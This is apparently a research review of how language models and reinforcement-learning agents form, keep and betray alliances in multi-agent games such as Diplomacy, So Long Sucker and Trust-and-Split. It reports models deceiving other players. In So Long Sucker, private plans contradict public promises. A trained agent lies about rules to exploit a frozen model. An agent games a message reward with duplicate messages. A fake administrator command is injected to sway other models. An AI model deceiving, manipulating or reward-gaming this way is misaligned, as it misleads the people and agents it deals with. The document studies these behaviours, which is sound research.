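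Models can break their announcements without betraying anyone, and can keep them without cooperating. In the Diner's Dilemma, Llama copies usually announced the expensive meal and ordered the cheap one. They earned 2.99 each, close to the 3 they would get if they all ordered the cheap meal every time. In El Farol, their payoff was almost exactly 0, which implies that they nearly always stayed home after announcing that they would go. Claude copies broke every announcement in the first round of the Diner's Dilemma and only 6% in the second. They still ordered the expensive meal but now usually announced it, so their average payoff stayed at 2.

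Payoffs in Public Goods give better evidence of adaptation. A group's average payoff is 5 plus half its average contribution, so average contributions can be calculated from the payoffs. Claude copies gave nothing in the first round and about 2.1 tokens each in the last. Llama copies started at about 2 tokens each and fell to 0.4. GPT-5.2 copies reached an average of 1 token in the second round but gave almost nothing by the end. Cooperation therefore emerged during play in one model and broke down in the other two. These changes involved cooperation within a whole group, though, not alliances against an outsider.

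In most of these games, a player can't help one partner without helping everyone else. Ordering a cheap meal, for example, lowers all five shares of the bill by the same amount. El Farol is different because exactly two players can go and profit. The same pair could go every round, or all five players could take turns in pairs. Either arrangement would give an average payoff of 4 per player per round. The actual averages were −0.88 for GPT-5.2, 0.71 for Claude and 0.01 for Llama, so neither a lasting pair nor regular turn-taking can have been common.

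Behavior in mixed groups looks more like ganging up. In the Diner's Dilemma, a single Llama that announced first among four Claudes earned an average of 0.02 per round, while the Claudes earned 2.62. The gap appeared in the first round and lasted all ten, despite the trust notes. Shi and colleagues suggest that Llama treats announcements as commitments, while Claude and GPT-5.2 treat them as cheap talk, meaning non-binding statements.

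The four Claudes didn't need to coordinate to produce this result. If they always ordered the expensive meal and Llama ordered the cheap one 52% of the time, the payoffs would be exactly those observed. Llama wasn't always the loser, either. When two Llamas played with three copies of GPT-5.2, the Llamas earned 4.38 each and the others 1.53. In El Farol, a lone Claude that announced last among four Llamas earned 8.55 per round, mostly by going to the bar while they stayed home. (The main text puts the payoff gaps in El Farol below 0.40, but the appendix lists gaps of up to 8.51.)

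Even the trust scores don't necessarily indicate loyalty. When Claude and GPT-5.2 played the Diner's Dilemma together, the agents' trust in one another rose from about 1.3 to 4 within a few rounds because their announcements had become accurate, although everyone kept ordering the expensive meal and earning 2.

*The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) also found large differences between models in a group contribution game. Without communication, Claude cooperated in every case and Qwen in none. In later conditions that allowed messages, Qwen broke 13.3% of its 143 explicit promises, about ten times the rate of any other model. These promises to contribute were made to the whole group, so breaking one did not necessarily betray an ally.

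### Games in which alliances must end

So Long Sucker, which John Nash and three other game theorists designed in 1950, gives players much more direct ways to help and betray each other. Four players start with chips of their own colour and place chips on shared piles. When two chips of the same colour land in a row, the player of that colour captures the pile. Players can help an ally by playing captured chips or giving them away. A player who has to move but has no chips is out unless somebody donates one, and the last player left wins. Allies can therefore keep each other in the game, but if they are the final two, their alliance has to end.

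In January 2026, the informal forum post *So Long Sucker* reported 162 games among language models, with 15,736 decisions. Most games had one copy each of Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-OSS 120B, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 32B. The models could talk publicly and could also write private thoughts. The winner depended heavily on the length of the game:

| Chips per player | Approximate length | GPT-OSS 120B wins | Gemini 3 Flash wins |
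|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 17 turns | 67% | 9% |
| 7 | 54 turns | 10% | 90% |

Gemini often proposed an "alliance bank", in which it would hold the other players' chips and return them later, but then it kept them. The post counts 107 cases in which a model's private thoughts contradicted its public statements. In one, a model planned to ally with Blue against Yellow and then betray Blue, while publicly telling Yellow that they should work together. This is a planned betrayal in Shi and colleagues' sense. GPT-OSS never wrote private thoughts, so the same method can't reveal whether it planned its betrayals. The post suggests that it made plausible promises without keeping track of the truth, but the absence of written private thoughts is weak evidence for that.

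A commenter objected that winning may require betrayal but not deception. For example, a player could tell a partner how likely it is to betray their deal and still win by trading better than the others. Skilled players might also stop believing promises near the end of the game, which would make lying less useful. The rules therefore explain why alliances collapse, but not why Gemini disguised its intentions.

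The strength of the opponents is another problem. The same discussion describes Kimi K2 losing track of who held which chips and claiming that active players were out. A model that follows a long game accurately would have a large advantage over such opponents, even if it were no more deceptive. Gemini's success in longer games could come from better record-keeping, better manipulation or both.

In 16 other games, four copies of Gemini played one another. The alliance bank disappeared, and the copies mentioned a "rotation protocol" for taking turns 377 times. The post concludes that Gemini exploits weak players and cooperates with equals. Gemini's weights were the same in both sets of games, so the change probably came from what the other players said and did. But this doesn't show that Gemini judged its opponents' ability. A proposal to take turns might simply appeal to other copies of the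 model that wrote it, and each mention then stays in the record and makes further mentions more likely.

The four copies each won about 25% of the games, but this doesn't show that they played fairly. Four identical players would each win about a quarter of the games even if they all cheated, as long as no seat had an advantage. The count of mentions also doesn't show whether the copies followed the protocol, or whether any pairs formed and replaced one another. Taking turns can't divide the win, since each game has only one winner.

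### Voting players out

Elimination games, which resemble the television show *Survivor*, also reward temporary alliances. In *Agent Island* (Murphy, 2026), seven models compete under anonymous names. In each of five rounds, every player picks another for a private talk, makes a public speech and then votes in secret to remove a player. The five eliminated players then choose the winner from the two finalists by vote. The experiment covers 999 games and 49 models.

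These rules encourage players to form voting blocs, because a few coordinated votes can decide a round if the other votes are scattered. They also make betrayal risky, since a player who votes out an ally may later need that ally's vote to win. But players learn only who has been removed, so they have to use the result and what others tell them to infer whether an ally voted as promised.

GPT-5.5 won 68 of its 152 games, or 45%, compared with 14% for an average player. This indicates skill at surviving and persuading, but doesn't show how it used alliances. Murphy found that, in the final vote, models were 8.3 percentage points more likely to support a finalist from their own developer. The effect was largest for OpenAI models, at 15.7 points, and was not statistically clear for Anthropic, Google or xAI models individually.

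This preference is not quite an alliance, because the eliminated voters can no longer win and gain nothing by supporting a finalist. Since the names are anonymous, the models may prefer a familiar style of argument, which would come from their training rather than from events in the game. They may also be rewarding players who helped them earlier, and the final votes alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

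An older community project, lechmazur's *Elimination Game Benchmark*, likewise has models talk in public and private, form alliances and vote one another out. A viewer for its logs, *Elimination Game*, shows the active alliances and votes as the game progresses. In one example from the blog post *A Game of Bots*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet kept an alliance secret and misstated its position in public to influence another player's vote. The post suggests asking a language model to pick the scariest messages from the logs, so its examples show that such behavior is possible, but not how common it is.

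Some voting games give allies less reason to turn on each other. In a game from *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), players must agree on whom to remove, and the survivors win once few enough players remain. The rules allow more than one survivor, so allies can win together.

Murphy's public logs contain the private messages, the votes and the stated reasons for them, which would be enough to trace alliances round by round. A researcher could count two players as allies if they agree on a target in private and both vote for it, and count a betrayal when one later votes against the other. Cycling would be harder to detect, because eliminated players can't return to an old alliance. For an alliance to pass through all three pairs in a group of three players and return to the first pair, all three would still have to be voting in the fourth round. With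 five elimination rounds, this could happen at most once.

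## What do trained agents and language models each do in Diplomacy?

Researchers have tested both reinforcement-learning agents and frozen language models in Diplomacy, which makes it the closest thing to a shared test of the two kinds of adaptation. An agent that learned without human games did poorly among people. Agents that stayed close to human play did much better and could find allies, though experts disagreed about how well. Frozen language models make agreements without any training for the game. Researchers tracked the promises of four of these models, which broke between a third and a half of their promises. Neither group of studies lists who was allied with whom each turn, so neither shows whether alliances rotate.

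### Support, talk and the temptation to betray

Seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and a player who controls 18 of them wins. More centres let a player build more units. Each turn, the players write their orders in secret and all the orders take effect at once. A unit can hold its province, move to a neighbouring one, or support another unit, including another player's. All units are equally strong, so an attack on a defended province fails without support.

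*Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (Anthony, Eccles and colleagues, 2020) gives an example. If France moves from Paris to Burgundy while Germany moves there from Munich, neither gets in. If a French unit in Marseilles supports the move, France has two units against one and succeeds. But an Italian attack on Marseilles cuts that support, and France fails again. Germany therefore needs Italy's help to keep France out, and Italy has to use a unit's turn to provide it, with no guarantee that Germany will return the favour.

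The way draws are scored can make betrayal more tempting. In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) score a draw by dividing the square of a player's number of centres by the sum of all players' squares. Suppose allies A and B hold 12 centres each and C holds 10, so each ally scores 37%. If the allies take two centres from C and share them, each scores 42%. If A takes two from B instead, A scores 49% and B drops to 25%.

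In the full game, players can talk before they write their orders. These talks are private and non-binding (*Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, 2025). In the "no-press" version, also called Gunboat, players can't send messages, so they can signal only through their orders, for example by supporting another player's unit.

### Self-play that starts from human games

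Anthony and colleagues began with a network that imitated human games and improved it through self-play in no-press Diplomacy. In each position, their algorithm samples candidate orders for one player and likely orders for the other six. It estimates how each candidate would do against those orders and picks the best. The network then learns to predict these improved choices, and the process repeats.

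The researchers ran 1,000 self-play games with each network to see how training changed relations between the powers. Training greatly reduced support for other powers' holds and greatly increased support for their moves, so the agents helped one another attack more often and defend less often. The researchers counted two powers as in conflict if either moved into the other's territory or helped another power do so. Among pairs close enough to fight, peace became less common, but a pair's state in one turn still predicted its state in the next about as well as before. A simpler reinforcement-learning method, A2C, weakened both.

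Two powers can stay at peace without being loyal to each other. These networks received only the current board and what had happened since the previous movement turn as input, so a betrayal from five turns earlier could influence an agent's decisions only through its effect on the board. Two powers may also leave each other alone because both are busy elsewhere. Peace between them doesn't show that they were working together against a third power, either.

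Anthony and colleagues also checked whether training cycled instead of improving the agent. In one test, a single saved version of the agent played against six copies of another, and nearly every version beat all the earlier ones. In a second test, each of seven players could choose any saved version to play on its behalf. The calculated equilibrium put most of its weight on the newest version, which suggests steady improvement. This held even when each new version learned only to beat the one before it, a method that leads to cycling in Matching Pennies.

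The sampling may explain this. In a much smaller game, Colonel Blotto, exact best responses made no progress, while responses based on random samples came much closer to equilibrium. The Diplomacy result is still good evidence against one kind of cycle, in which later agents can no longer beat earlier ones. It doesn't rule out rotating alliances, because an agent can become stronger while its partners keep changing.

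### Learning without human games

The agent DORA learned entirely by self-play from random weights. According to Bakhtin and colleagues, it became superhuman in a two-player version of Diplomacy. In the seven-player game, it did very well with copies of itself but poorly with six humanlike agents. They also cite a finding that two agents trained separately and equally well can each look very weak among copies of the other, because they have learned incompatible ways of playing. Some of what agents learn about cooperation in joint training may therefore help only with the partners they trained with.

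Bakhtin and colleagues tested DORA and three other agents in a no-press tournament with 62 people. Each of the 200 games had one agent and six people, all playing anonymously, so nobody could carry a reputation from one game to the next. DORA averaged 13% over its 50 games, close to the one-seventh (14.3%) an average player would get. It ranked 32nd of the 43 participants who played at least five games.

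Three expert players then reviewed games from all four agents without knowing which was which. One said that DORA attacked too many players at once without accounting for how this would turn them against it. Another noted that DORA, playing as France, attacked Italy, its only ally at the time. The same expert thought it didn't allow for vindictiveness, since it seemed to expect others always to make the best move. In training, copies of DORA may rarely have made worse moves just to punish it, which would have left it unprepared for people who did.

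### Training that stays close to human play

Bakhtin and colleagues' own agent, Diplodocus, also learned by self-play, but with a penalty for straying from human habits. On each turn, its planning algorithm looks for orders that maximise

expected score − λ × (distance from the human policy).

The human policy is a network that imitates human games. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. Once the algorithm has run for long enough, the probability of each action is proportional to

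(human probability) × exp(expected score / λ).

Suppose people betray an ally 10% of the time in a given position, and betrayal would raise the expected score by 0.02. With λ = 0.1, the algorithm betrays about 12% of the time. With λ = 0.01, it betrays 45% of the time, and with λ = 0.0001, it almost always does.

Diplodocus uses a range of λ values to predict what the other players will do, but after the first turn it chooses its own orders with λ = 0.0001. Human habits therefore have little direct effect on its orders and matter mainly through its predictions of the other players, so it should avoid a betrayal if it expects the consequences to hurt its position.

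The two versions of Diplodocus averaged 27% and 26% in the tournament and ranked first and third. An agent trained only to exploit a fixed imitation of human play averaged 23% and ranked sixth. The standard errors were 4 points, so these results don't clearly separate the three agents. Both versions of Diplodocus did much better than DORA.

All three experts chose a version of Diplodocus as the agent they would most like to cooperate with, but they disagreed about which version cooperated well. One expert called Diplodocus-High's ability to cooperate "low" and another "very strong". The third liked its signals but said it often kept proposing an alliance to a player who was attacking it. Two experts praised the way Diplodocus-Low signalled alliances. One of them added that the agent seemed to reconsider its alliances every turn, which sometimes ended them before they brought any benefit.

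That habit may come from how the agent plans. Every turn, it runs a new search over up to 30 likely sets of orders for each player, and nothing in the calculation rewards it for staying with a partner. If the planning method is the cause, the agent's alliances could end during a game without any change in its weights, as a frozen model's alliances can. However, the comment is one expert's impression of a few games, not a count of broken alliances.

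Diplodocus was trained to stay close to human play, but it repeatedly found strategies that experienced players usually avoid, according to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which draws on the views of professional players. For example, it played Germany, which traditionally relies on armies, mainly with fleets early in the game.

### Agents that negotiate

*Human-Level Play in the Game of Diplomacy by Combining Language Models with Strategic Reasoning* (Meta Fundamental AI Research Diplomacy Team, 2022) introduced Cicero, the first agent to reach human level in the version of Diplomacy with messages. Cicero combines a language model with planning and reinforcement learning. Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, note that it also needed extensive training on human play. They cite Wongkamjan and colleagues (2024), who attribute Cicero's success mainly to strategy rather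 than communication. *AI Finds A Way*, however, describes Cicero as having learned to exploit features of the negotiation phase. Cicero's results are therefore weak evidence that talk alone can create or preserve an alliance.

Other trained agents negotiated with each other instead of with people. Bachrach and Kramár (2022) designed algorithms that let agents communicate and agree on joint plans. According to a press release from Nature Asia, these agents outperformed agents that couldn't negotiate. Agents that broke agreements initially had an advantage in some conditions, but it shrank greatly when their peers were inclined to sanction them.

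In Gifting, the game fined players who broke contracts. Here the other players punish them, which is closer to how people keep alliances together in Diplomacy. The result shows that sanctions can protect agreements, but because the researchers designed the negotiation algorithms, it doesn't show that independent learners would discover how to make and enforce them.

### Language models playing France

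Duffy and colleagues built a text version of the full game that lets an unmodified language model play. The prompt describes the board and includes earlier orders, recent messages and the model's private diary. In the main benchmark, the tested model plays France against six copies of Devstral-Small, a model with 24 billion parameters. Each tested model plays 20 games, which have three rounds of negotiation per phase and end by the game year 1925.

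After negotiating, each power rates every other power as an enemy (−2), unfriendly (−1), neutral (0), friendly (1) or an ally (2). The ratings France received usually fell as its army grew. OpenAI's o3 kept good relations with the other powers despite its large armies, in marked contrast to Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2. Yet the two models had nearly the same average score, which counts years survived and centres held, plus a bonus for an early win.

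Duffy and colleagues suspected that friendship was holding o3 back by making it reluctant to attack its allies, so they ran the same benchmark without messages. The gap between the two models grew:

| Version | o3's lead over Kimi-K2 | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| With messages | 0.65 points | 0.79 |
| Without messages | 3.1 points | 0.021 |

The two leads may not really differ, which weakens this evidence. The p-values imply standard errors of roughly 2.4 and 1.3 points. The difference between the leads is 2.45 points, with a standard error of about 2.7, so chance could easily have produced it. Even if the difference is real, messages might have helped Kimi-K2 instead of restraining o3.

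The ratings are an imperfect record of alliances because the two sides often disagree. GPT-4o rated more than 40% of its relationships lower than the other side did, while Llama 4 Maverick rated about 40% of its relationships higher. Kimi-K2, Grok 4 and DeepSeek agreed with the other side 60% to 70% of the time. A researcher could count an alliance only when both powers call each other allies, and then check whether their orders supported each other. Since the models update their ratings throughout the game, this would show when alliances form and end, and whether they rotate.

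Messages alone can also change the ratings. In another experiment, every other power began as Turkey's enemy, and Turkey had one negotiation phase to improve their ratings of it. Any improvement counted as a success. Lies succeeded 11% of the time, compared with 31% for a fake administrator's command inserted into Turkey's messages. All the targets ran on Mistral-Small, so stronger models might resist better. The experiment also didn't test whether the targets then treated Turkey differently on the board.

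### Which promises the models broke

To measure betrayal, Duffy and colleagues used GPT-4o to find France's promises and judge whether its next orders kept them. They analysed eight games for each of four models, which broke these shares of their promises:

| Model | Defence | Neutrality | Joint attack | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 34% | 25% | 62% | 74% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19% | 10% | 60% | 66% |
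| Kimi-K2 | 49% | 30% | 62% | 72% |
| Mistral-Small | 29% | 23% | 78% | 76% |

On average, the four models broke between 35.2% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) and 51.2% (Kimi-K2) of their promises. These two models differed mainly because Kimi-K2 more often attacked or interfered after promising not to. Kimi-K2 also made many more promises about joint attacks, which all four models often broke, but this explains little of the gap. With Gemini's mix of promises, Kimi-K2 would still have broken about 48%.

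Duffy and colleagues interpret the overall pattern as strategic, because the models keep promises that require little sacrifice and break those that would limit their freedom. There is also a simpler explanation for some of these "betrayals". They were probably mistakes, since failing to act counted as breaking a promise. A model can keep a promise of neutrality by doing nothing, but to keep a promise of support it has to issue one particular order. The prompt made this harder, because it left support for other powers' units out of its list of possible orders and told the model to work those orders out itself. Models also wrote many invalid orders, 6% to 14% in the benchmark.

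The judging makes the rates more uncertain. In a check on 50 messages, GPT-4o judges agreed 84% of the time, which is only moderate agreement after allowing for chance. The rates also don't show whether a model intended to break a promise when making it, which Shi and colleagues measured in simpler games. The data to measure this in Diplomacy may exist, because the model is prompted after each negotiation to state which moves it has agreed to and whether it intends to make them.

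The logs contain clear betrayals. In one game, Kimi-K2, playing France, demanded under threat that Italy withdraw its armies. Italy complied fully, but France later invaded. In another game, Kimi-K2 played Turkey against o3's Russia. It gave up Constantinople in exchange for a ceasefire, lost the rest of its territory, and passed intelligence about Italy to Russia while Russia was eliminating Turkey. Duffy and colleagues conclude that Kimi-K2 dominates weak opponents and submits to strong ones. That would be in-context adaptation, but Kimi-K2 also played a different power from a different board position in each game, so the two games don't isolate the effect of the opponent.

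### Comparing the two bodies of evidence

The studies overlap on several questions but rarely use the same measure:

| Question | Trained agents | Frozen language models |
|---|---|---|
| Do they support other powers? | Training increased support for attacks and reduced support for defence | They broke 66% to 76% of their promises of support |
| Do they break agreements? | Sanctions sharply reduced the advantage of doing so | They broke 35% to 51% of promises on average |
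| Do relations last? | Peace or conflict between two powers tended to persist | Ratings of a power usually fell as it grew |
| Can they play with strangers? | DORA scored 13% among people and Diplodocus 26% to 27% | The main benchmark used one small model as every opponent |

Anthony and colleagues counted all support for other powers in games without messages, while Duffy and colleagues checked whether France carried out what it had promised. The support figures would be hard to compare even if both studies had counted the same orders, because prompts can also change the mix of orders. Duffy and colleagues cut the share of Mistral-Small's orders that were holds from 58.9% to 24.1% by rewriting its instructions, without changing its weights. One version told it to support its own attacks first and its allies' moves second. The standard instructions also told models to "expand aggressively",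 which could encourage betrayal.

It is hard to credit reinforcement learning for the trained agents' cooperation, because most of them began by imitating people or stayed close to human play. DORA is the clearest case of learning from self-play alone, and it cooperated worst with people. Language models have also learned from people, through text, so they might share enough conventions with strangers to form alliances quickly. But games against copies of Devstral-Small can't show whether people would accept them as allies.

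Diplodocus and the language models also differ in their use of search. Diplodocus calculates likely responses to its orders before every move, while the language models in the benchmark had to reason from the prompt. If Diplodocus keeps a useful ally for longer, the reason could be search rather than training. A fair test would compare two copies of the same model, with the same prompts, opponents and planning tools, after training only one of them on earlier games.

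### One language model before and after training

Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, come closest to such a test. They trained Qwen3-235B with reinforcement learning on the text version of Diplomacy that Duffy and colleagues built. Each run had 25 training rounds of 128 games. The algorithm compared games in groups of 16 and reinforced play that earned more than the group's average. It isn't clear that the opponents were learning too, so this may not be co-training.

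The model earned 1 point for each centre gained and lost 1 for each centre lost. It also earned 0.02 for each message it sent during a movement phase, but nothing for keeping promises or maintaining alliances. It learned to send duplicate messages, an easy way to collect the message reward, and also began writing duplicate diary entries, which earned nothing. More talk of alliances late in training would therefore be poor evidence that the model was forming more of them.

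Yan and colleagues used other language models to generate hypotheses about how play had changed. One was that the agent increasingly focused on Germany and joined coordinated alliances against it. People told about the growing focus on Germany became 41 percentage points better at telling early games from late ones. This hints that training produced an alliance against a particular outsider, but the study collected only 277 responses across 18 hypotheses, and an agent could focus on Germany without having an ally. Another hypothesis was that the agent proposed pacts while secretly planning to attack the same powers. Being told this didn't help language-model judges by a statistically significant amount.

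Yan and colleagues also put ten behaviours from their analysis into the prompt of an untrained Qwen3 model playing France. Its average score rose about 14%, from 38.20 to 43.65. They describe ten games per condition and report p = 0.006, but that value fits 20 games per condition. With ten, the same averages and spreads would give a p-value slightly above 0.05. If the effect is real, a frozen model can score higher when given a written description of a trained model's behaviour. They measured the gain in score, not in how long France kept its allies.

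## What happens when agents that adapt in context are also trained against one another?

When ordinary reinforcement learning trains language models against one another, models that cooperate at first can become greedy. Two changes have preserved cooperation: a training rule that takes account of how the other player is doing, and continued play against opponents with very different strategies. The main experiments have only two players, so they show how a partnership can survive training but not how one forms against an outsider.

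When Yan and colleagues trained Qwen3-235B on Diplomacy, it wasn't clear that its opponents were learning too. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained small open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, each by self-play, so both players improved together. The models could also read the record of earlier rounds, so they could adapt within a game as well as across games.

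### Three two-player dilemmas

Each game lasts 10 rounds. The simplest is the prisoner's dilemma, with its moves renamed A and B so that the models could not just recall the famous game.

In Split No-Comm, two players divide hats, books and balls. Each item is worth either 1 or 10 to a player, and both players can see all the values. Each player proposes how many of each item to keep. If the proposals add up to more than the supply, the game divides the items in proportion to what each player asked for. The pair earns most when each item goes to whoever values it more.

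Trust-and-Split adds conversation. The players divide 10 coins, and each privately holds rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each coin at 10, and the other values it at 1. Each sends one message, which may be a lie, and then proposes how many coins to keep. The players see both hands and both proposals before the next round. If they tell the truth and give every coin to the player with the winning hand, they earn 100 between them. If both demand all the coins, each gets five, worth 50 to the player with the winning hand and 5 to the other. The player with the losing hand can therefore gain 5 by demanding everything, but its partner loses 50.

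The rules imply these average payoffs per round:

| Game | Exploiting a cooperator | Mutual cooperation | Mutual greed | Being exploited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Split No-Comm | 141.7 | 127.5 | 82.5 | 68.3 |
| Trust-and-Split | 52.5 | 50 | 27.5 | 25 |

All three games have the payoff order of a prisoner's dilemma, though in Trust-and-Split the gain from defecting is small compared with what the pair loses when both defect.

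### How ordinary training made the models greedy

Piche and colleagues call their basic training method multi-agent GRPO, after group relative policy optimization, a common way to train language models. It judges each move by comparing similar games. The researchers run a group of K games with the same random seed, so that the same items or hands come up in each. For a given player and round, the advantage in one game is

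(reward from that round to the end) − (average of the same quantity in the other K − 1 games),

with later rewards counting slightly less. Suppose a player earns 20, 30, 30 and 40 from round 3 onwards in four such games. In the last game its advantage is 40 − 26.7 = 13.3, so training makes whatever the model wrote in round 3 of that game more likely. Each player counts only its own reward, which makes this a form of naive multi-agent reinforcement learning. The updates change a small set of added weights and leave the original model as it was.

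Every model ended at the payoff for mutual greed in every game. In the prisoner's dilemma, all of them started above that level and gradually fell to it. In the other two games, only the Qwen models briefly did better before their payoffs collapsed, while Llama and Gemma started low and went straight to greedy play. In Split No-Comm, the agents learned to ask for the maximum of every item. In Trust-and-Split, they told the truth about their hands and then demanded all the coins. Claude similarly made accurate announcements but played selfishly in the Diner's Dilemma.

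The fixed length of 10 rounds favours defection, but it probably isn't the whole explanation, because Piche and colleagues found no difference between training with fixed and random game lengths.

In Trust-and-Split, agents trained to maximise their combined reward earned 49.9 each when they played one another, almost the maximum. Against greedy agents they earned only 17.5, while the greedy agents earned 50.6. Since 17.5 is less than the 25 in the table, the cooperative agents must sometimes have asked for too few coins even when they held the winning hand.

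### Training against a frozen model

Piche and colleagues also trained Qwen-2.5-7B against an opponent that couldn't learn between games, the much larger GPT-OSS-120B set to low reasoning effort. After about 50 training steps on Trust-and-Split, the small model began to exploit the large one, and the gap between their rewards kept growing.

The trained agent exploited GPT-OSS partly by lying about the rules. For instance, when it held scissors against rock, it would claim that scissors beat rock, that it therefore valued the coins more, and that GPT-OSS should ask for less. GPT-OSS went along with this. In a sample game, it spent its reasoning on arithmetic and did not consider that the other player might be deceiving it. GPT-5 nano, also at low reasoning effort, was exploited in a similar way after roughly 150 steps, though the researchers could afford only one training run against it.

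The trained agent has the advantage whatever the size of the models, because the frozen model has only ten rounds to notice a trick, while the trained agent can keep trying across games until something works. A frozen player in an alliance game would face the same difficulty if its rivals were training against it. Models with more time to reason might resist better, but these experiments did not test this.

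### A training rule that answers help with help

To stop the agents from becoming greedy, Piche and colleagues used Advantage Alignment. Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues had developed this method for small networks in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (2024). It is a form of opponent shaping, in which a learner tries to influence what the other players do or learn.

The method assumes that players choose an action more often when they expect it to bring more reward. Suppose player 2 does something in round 3 that helps player 1. Player 1 would like to see it again, and can make it more attractive by treating player 2 well in the rounds that follow. If player 2's action hurt player 1, player 1 should do the opposite. In the training rule, player 1's action in round t gets the credit

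A₁(t) + βγ × H₁(t) × A₂(t).

A₁(t) and A₂(t) are the two players' advantages in that round, and H₁(t) sums up how well player 1 has been doing:

H₁(t) = γA₁(t − 1) + γ²A₁(t − 2) + …

The number γ is slightly below 1, which gives recent rounds more weight, and β sets the strength of the extra term. When β is 0, the rule is ordinary multi-agent GRPO.

For example, take β = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, the values that Piche and colleagues used in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that defecting has an advantage of 1 for player 1 and −2 for player 2, while cooperating has −1 and 2. If only one round has gone before, and player 1's advantage in it was either 2 or −2, the credits are:

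| Player 1's previous round | Credit for cooperating | Credit for defecting |
|---|---|---|
| Went well (2) | −1 + 1.62 = 0.62 | 1 − 1.62 = −0.62 |
| Went badly (−2) | −1 − 1.62 = −2.62 | 1 + 1.62 = 2.62 |

Ordinary training would favour defecting in both rows. The extra term favours cooperating after a good round and defecting after a bad one, which is close to tit-for-tat. Duque and colleagues found that small networks trained this way learned a policy similar to tit-for-tat in the prisoner's dilemma.

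During training, the rule requires a measure of how well the other player is doing as well as the agent's own reward, although the finished agent no longer needs this measure. Duque and colleagues prove that the extra term has no effect once the players are at a Nash equilibrium, so it can't move a pair out of permanent mutual defection, which is one such equilibrium. If the term's strength, β, is too small, agents act greedily again, and if it is too large, an agent can learn to do badly on purpose because this increases the extra term.

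### What the rule achieved

Piche and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B with the full method, and then removed one part at a time. The full method included a pool of past versions of the agent, which supplied the opponent in half of the training games. These are average rewards per round over three training runs:

| Training | Prisoner's dilemma | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 2.96 | 111.4 | 41.3 |
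| Without past versions | 2.84 | 82.7 | 42.1 |
| Without comparing games that share a seed | 2.96 | 108.3 | 27.0 |
| Without the extra term | 1.0 | 83.5 | 29.0 |

Without the extra term, every run became greedy, even with the pool of past versions. The pool made a large difference only in Split No-Comm, and only when combined with the extra term.

The trained agents used the record to decide how to treat a partner. In a sample game of Trust-and-Split, an agent began to demand too much after its partner did, and went back to cooperating once its partner did. Earlier training had produced this in-context adaptation. In Trust-and-Split, the agents lost a little to greedy opponents, earning 26.2 to their 30.0, and took advantage of unconditional cooperators, earning 44.9 to their 37.1.

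This way of playing also changed what other learners found profitable. A naive agent trained against frozen Advantage Alignment agents learned to cooperate instead of exploiting them as it had exploited GPT-OSS. So frozen weights do not by themselves make a player easy to exploit. Instructing an untrained model to play tit-for-tat was less effective. The model reciprocated in the prisoner's dilemma but did not achieve robust cooperation in the other two games.

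Piche and colleagues report that the method failed in two of eight training runs, which ended in greedy play. Their results by game show two such runs in each of the splitting games and one unstable run in the prisoner's dilemma. If two runs stayed at the greedy payoff, the other six must have averaged about 119 out of 127.5 in Split No-Comm and 46 out of 50 in Trust-and-Split. The reported averages are therefore lower than what a successful run achieved and much higher than what a failed one did.

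The failures may be weak evidence about incentives. In the poor runs, the probabilities the model used to write its answers stopped matching those the training software used to update it. The updates then went wrong, and the model often stopped following the required format. Another model, Olmo3 7B, broke down in all three of its runs with settings the researchers had chosen for Qwen. A collapse in rewards can thus come from a technical fault as well as a change of strategy.

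### Learning to read an opponent

Weis and colleagues got agents to cooperate without a special rule for assigning credit. They trained small recurrent networks, which process a game one round at a time and carry a memory of 128 numbers between rounds. The networks played a 100-round prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation earns each player 1 and mutual defection earns each 0. If only one player defects, the defector earns 2 and the cooperator loses 1.

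Each learner played half of its games against another learner. In the other half, it played against a fixed strategy defined by five random probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The learner was not told which kind of opponent it had.

These random opponents rarely teach cooperation directly. A simplified opponent might cooperate with probability a after the learner cooperates and b after the learner defects. Against it, always cooperating earns 2a − 1 per round and always defecting earns 2b, so cooperating is better only if a exceeds b by more than one half. If a and b are random, this happens one time in eight. A learner therefore does best by working out what kind of opponent it faces and, more often than not, exploiting it.

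Weis and colleagues tried two training methods. The first, A2C, is a standard form of naive multi-agent reinforcement learning. The second, which they call predictive policy improvement, trains a network to predict the whole course of a game, including its own moves. Before each move, the agent simulates 15 further rounds for each option and shifts its usual probabilities towards the option that turns out better. The formula has the same form as the one in Diplodocus, but uses the agent's own usual play in place of human play. An option that looks 10 points better gains only about 10% in relative odds. The network then learns from all the games so far, and the process repeats 30 times.

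With half of the games against random strategies, agents trained by either method came to cooperate with each other.

### From adaptation to extortion to cooperation

To find out why, Weis and colleagues split the process into stages. They first trained an agent only against the random strategies. With its weights fixed, this agent could then move towards the best response to a particular opponent within a single game.

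They froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned extortion, which means making cooperation worthwhile for the opponent while keeping most of the gain. A simple extortioner in this game might cooperate 80% of the time after mutual cooperation, 50% after exploiting its opponent, 30% after being exploited and never after mutual defection. An opponent that always cooperates with it earns about 0.43 per round, while the extortioner earns about 1.29. An opponent that always defects soon settles into permanent mutual defection and earns 0. Cooperating is the better reply, even though the extortioner earns three times as much. A player that adapts towards whatever earns it the most will therefore give in to the extortion.

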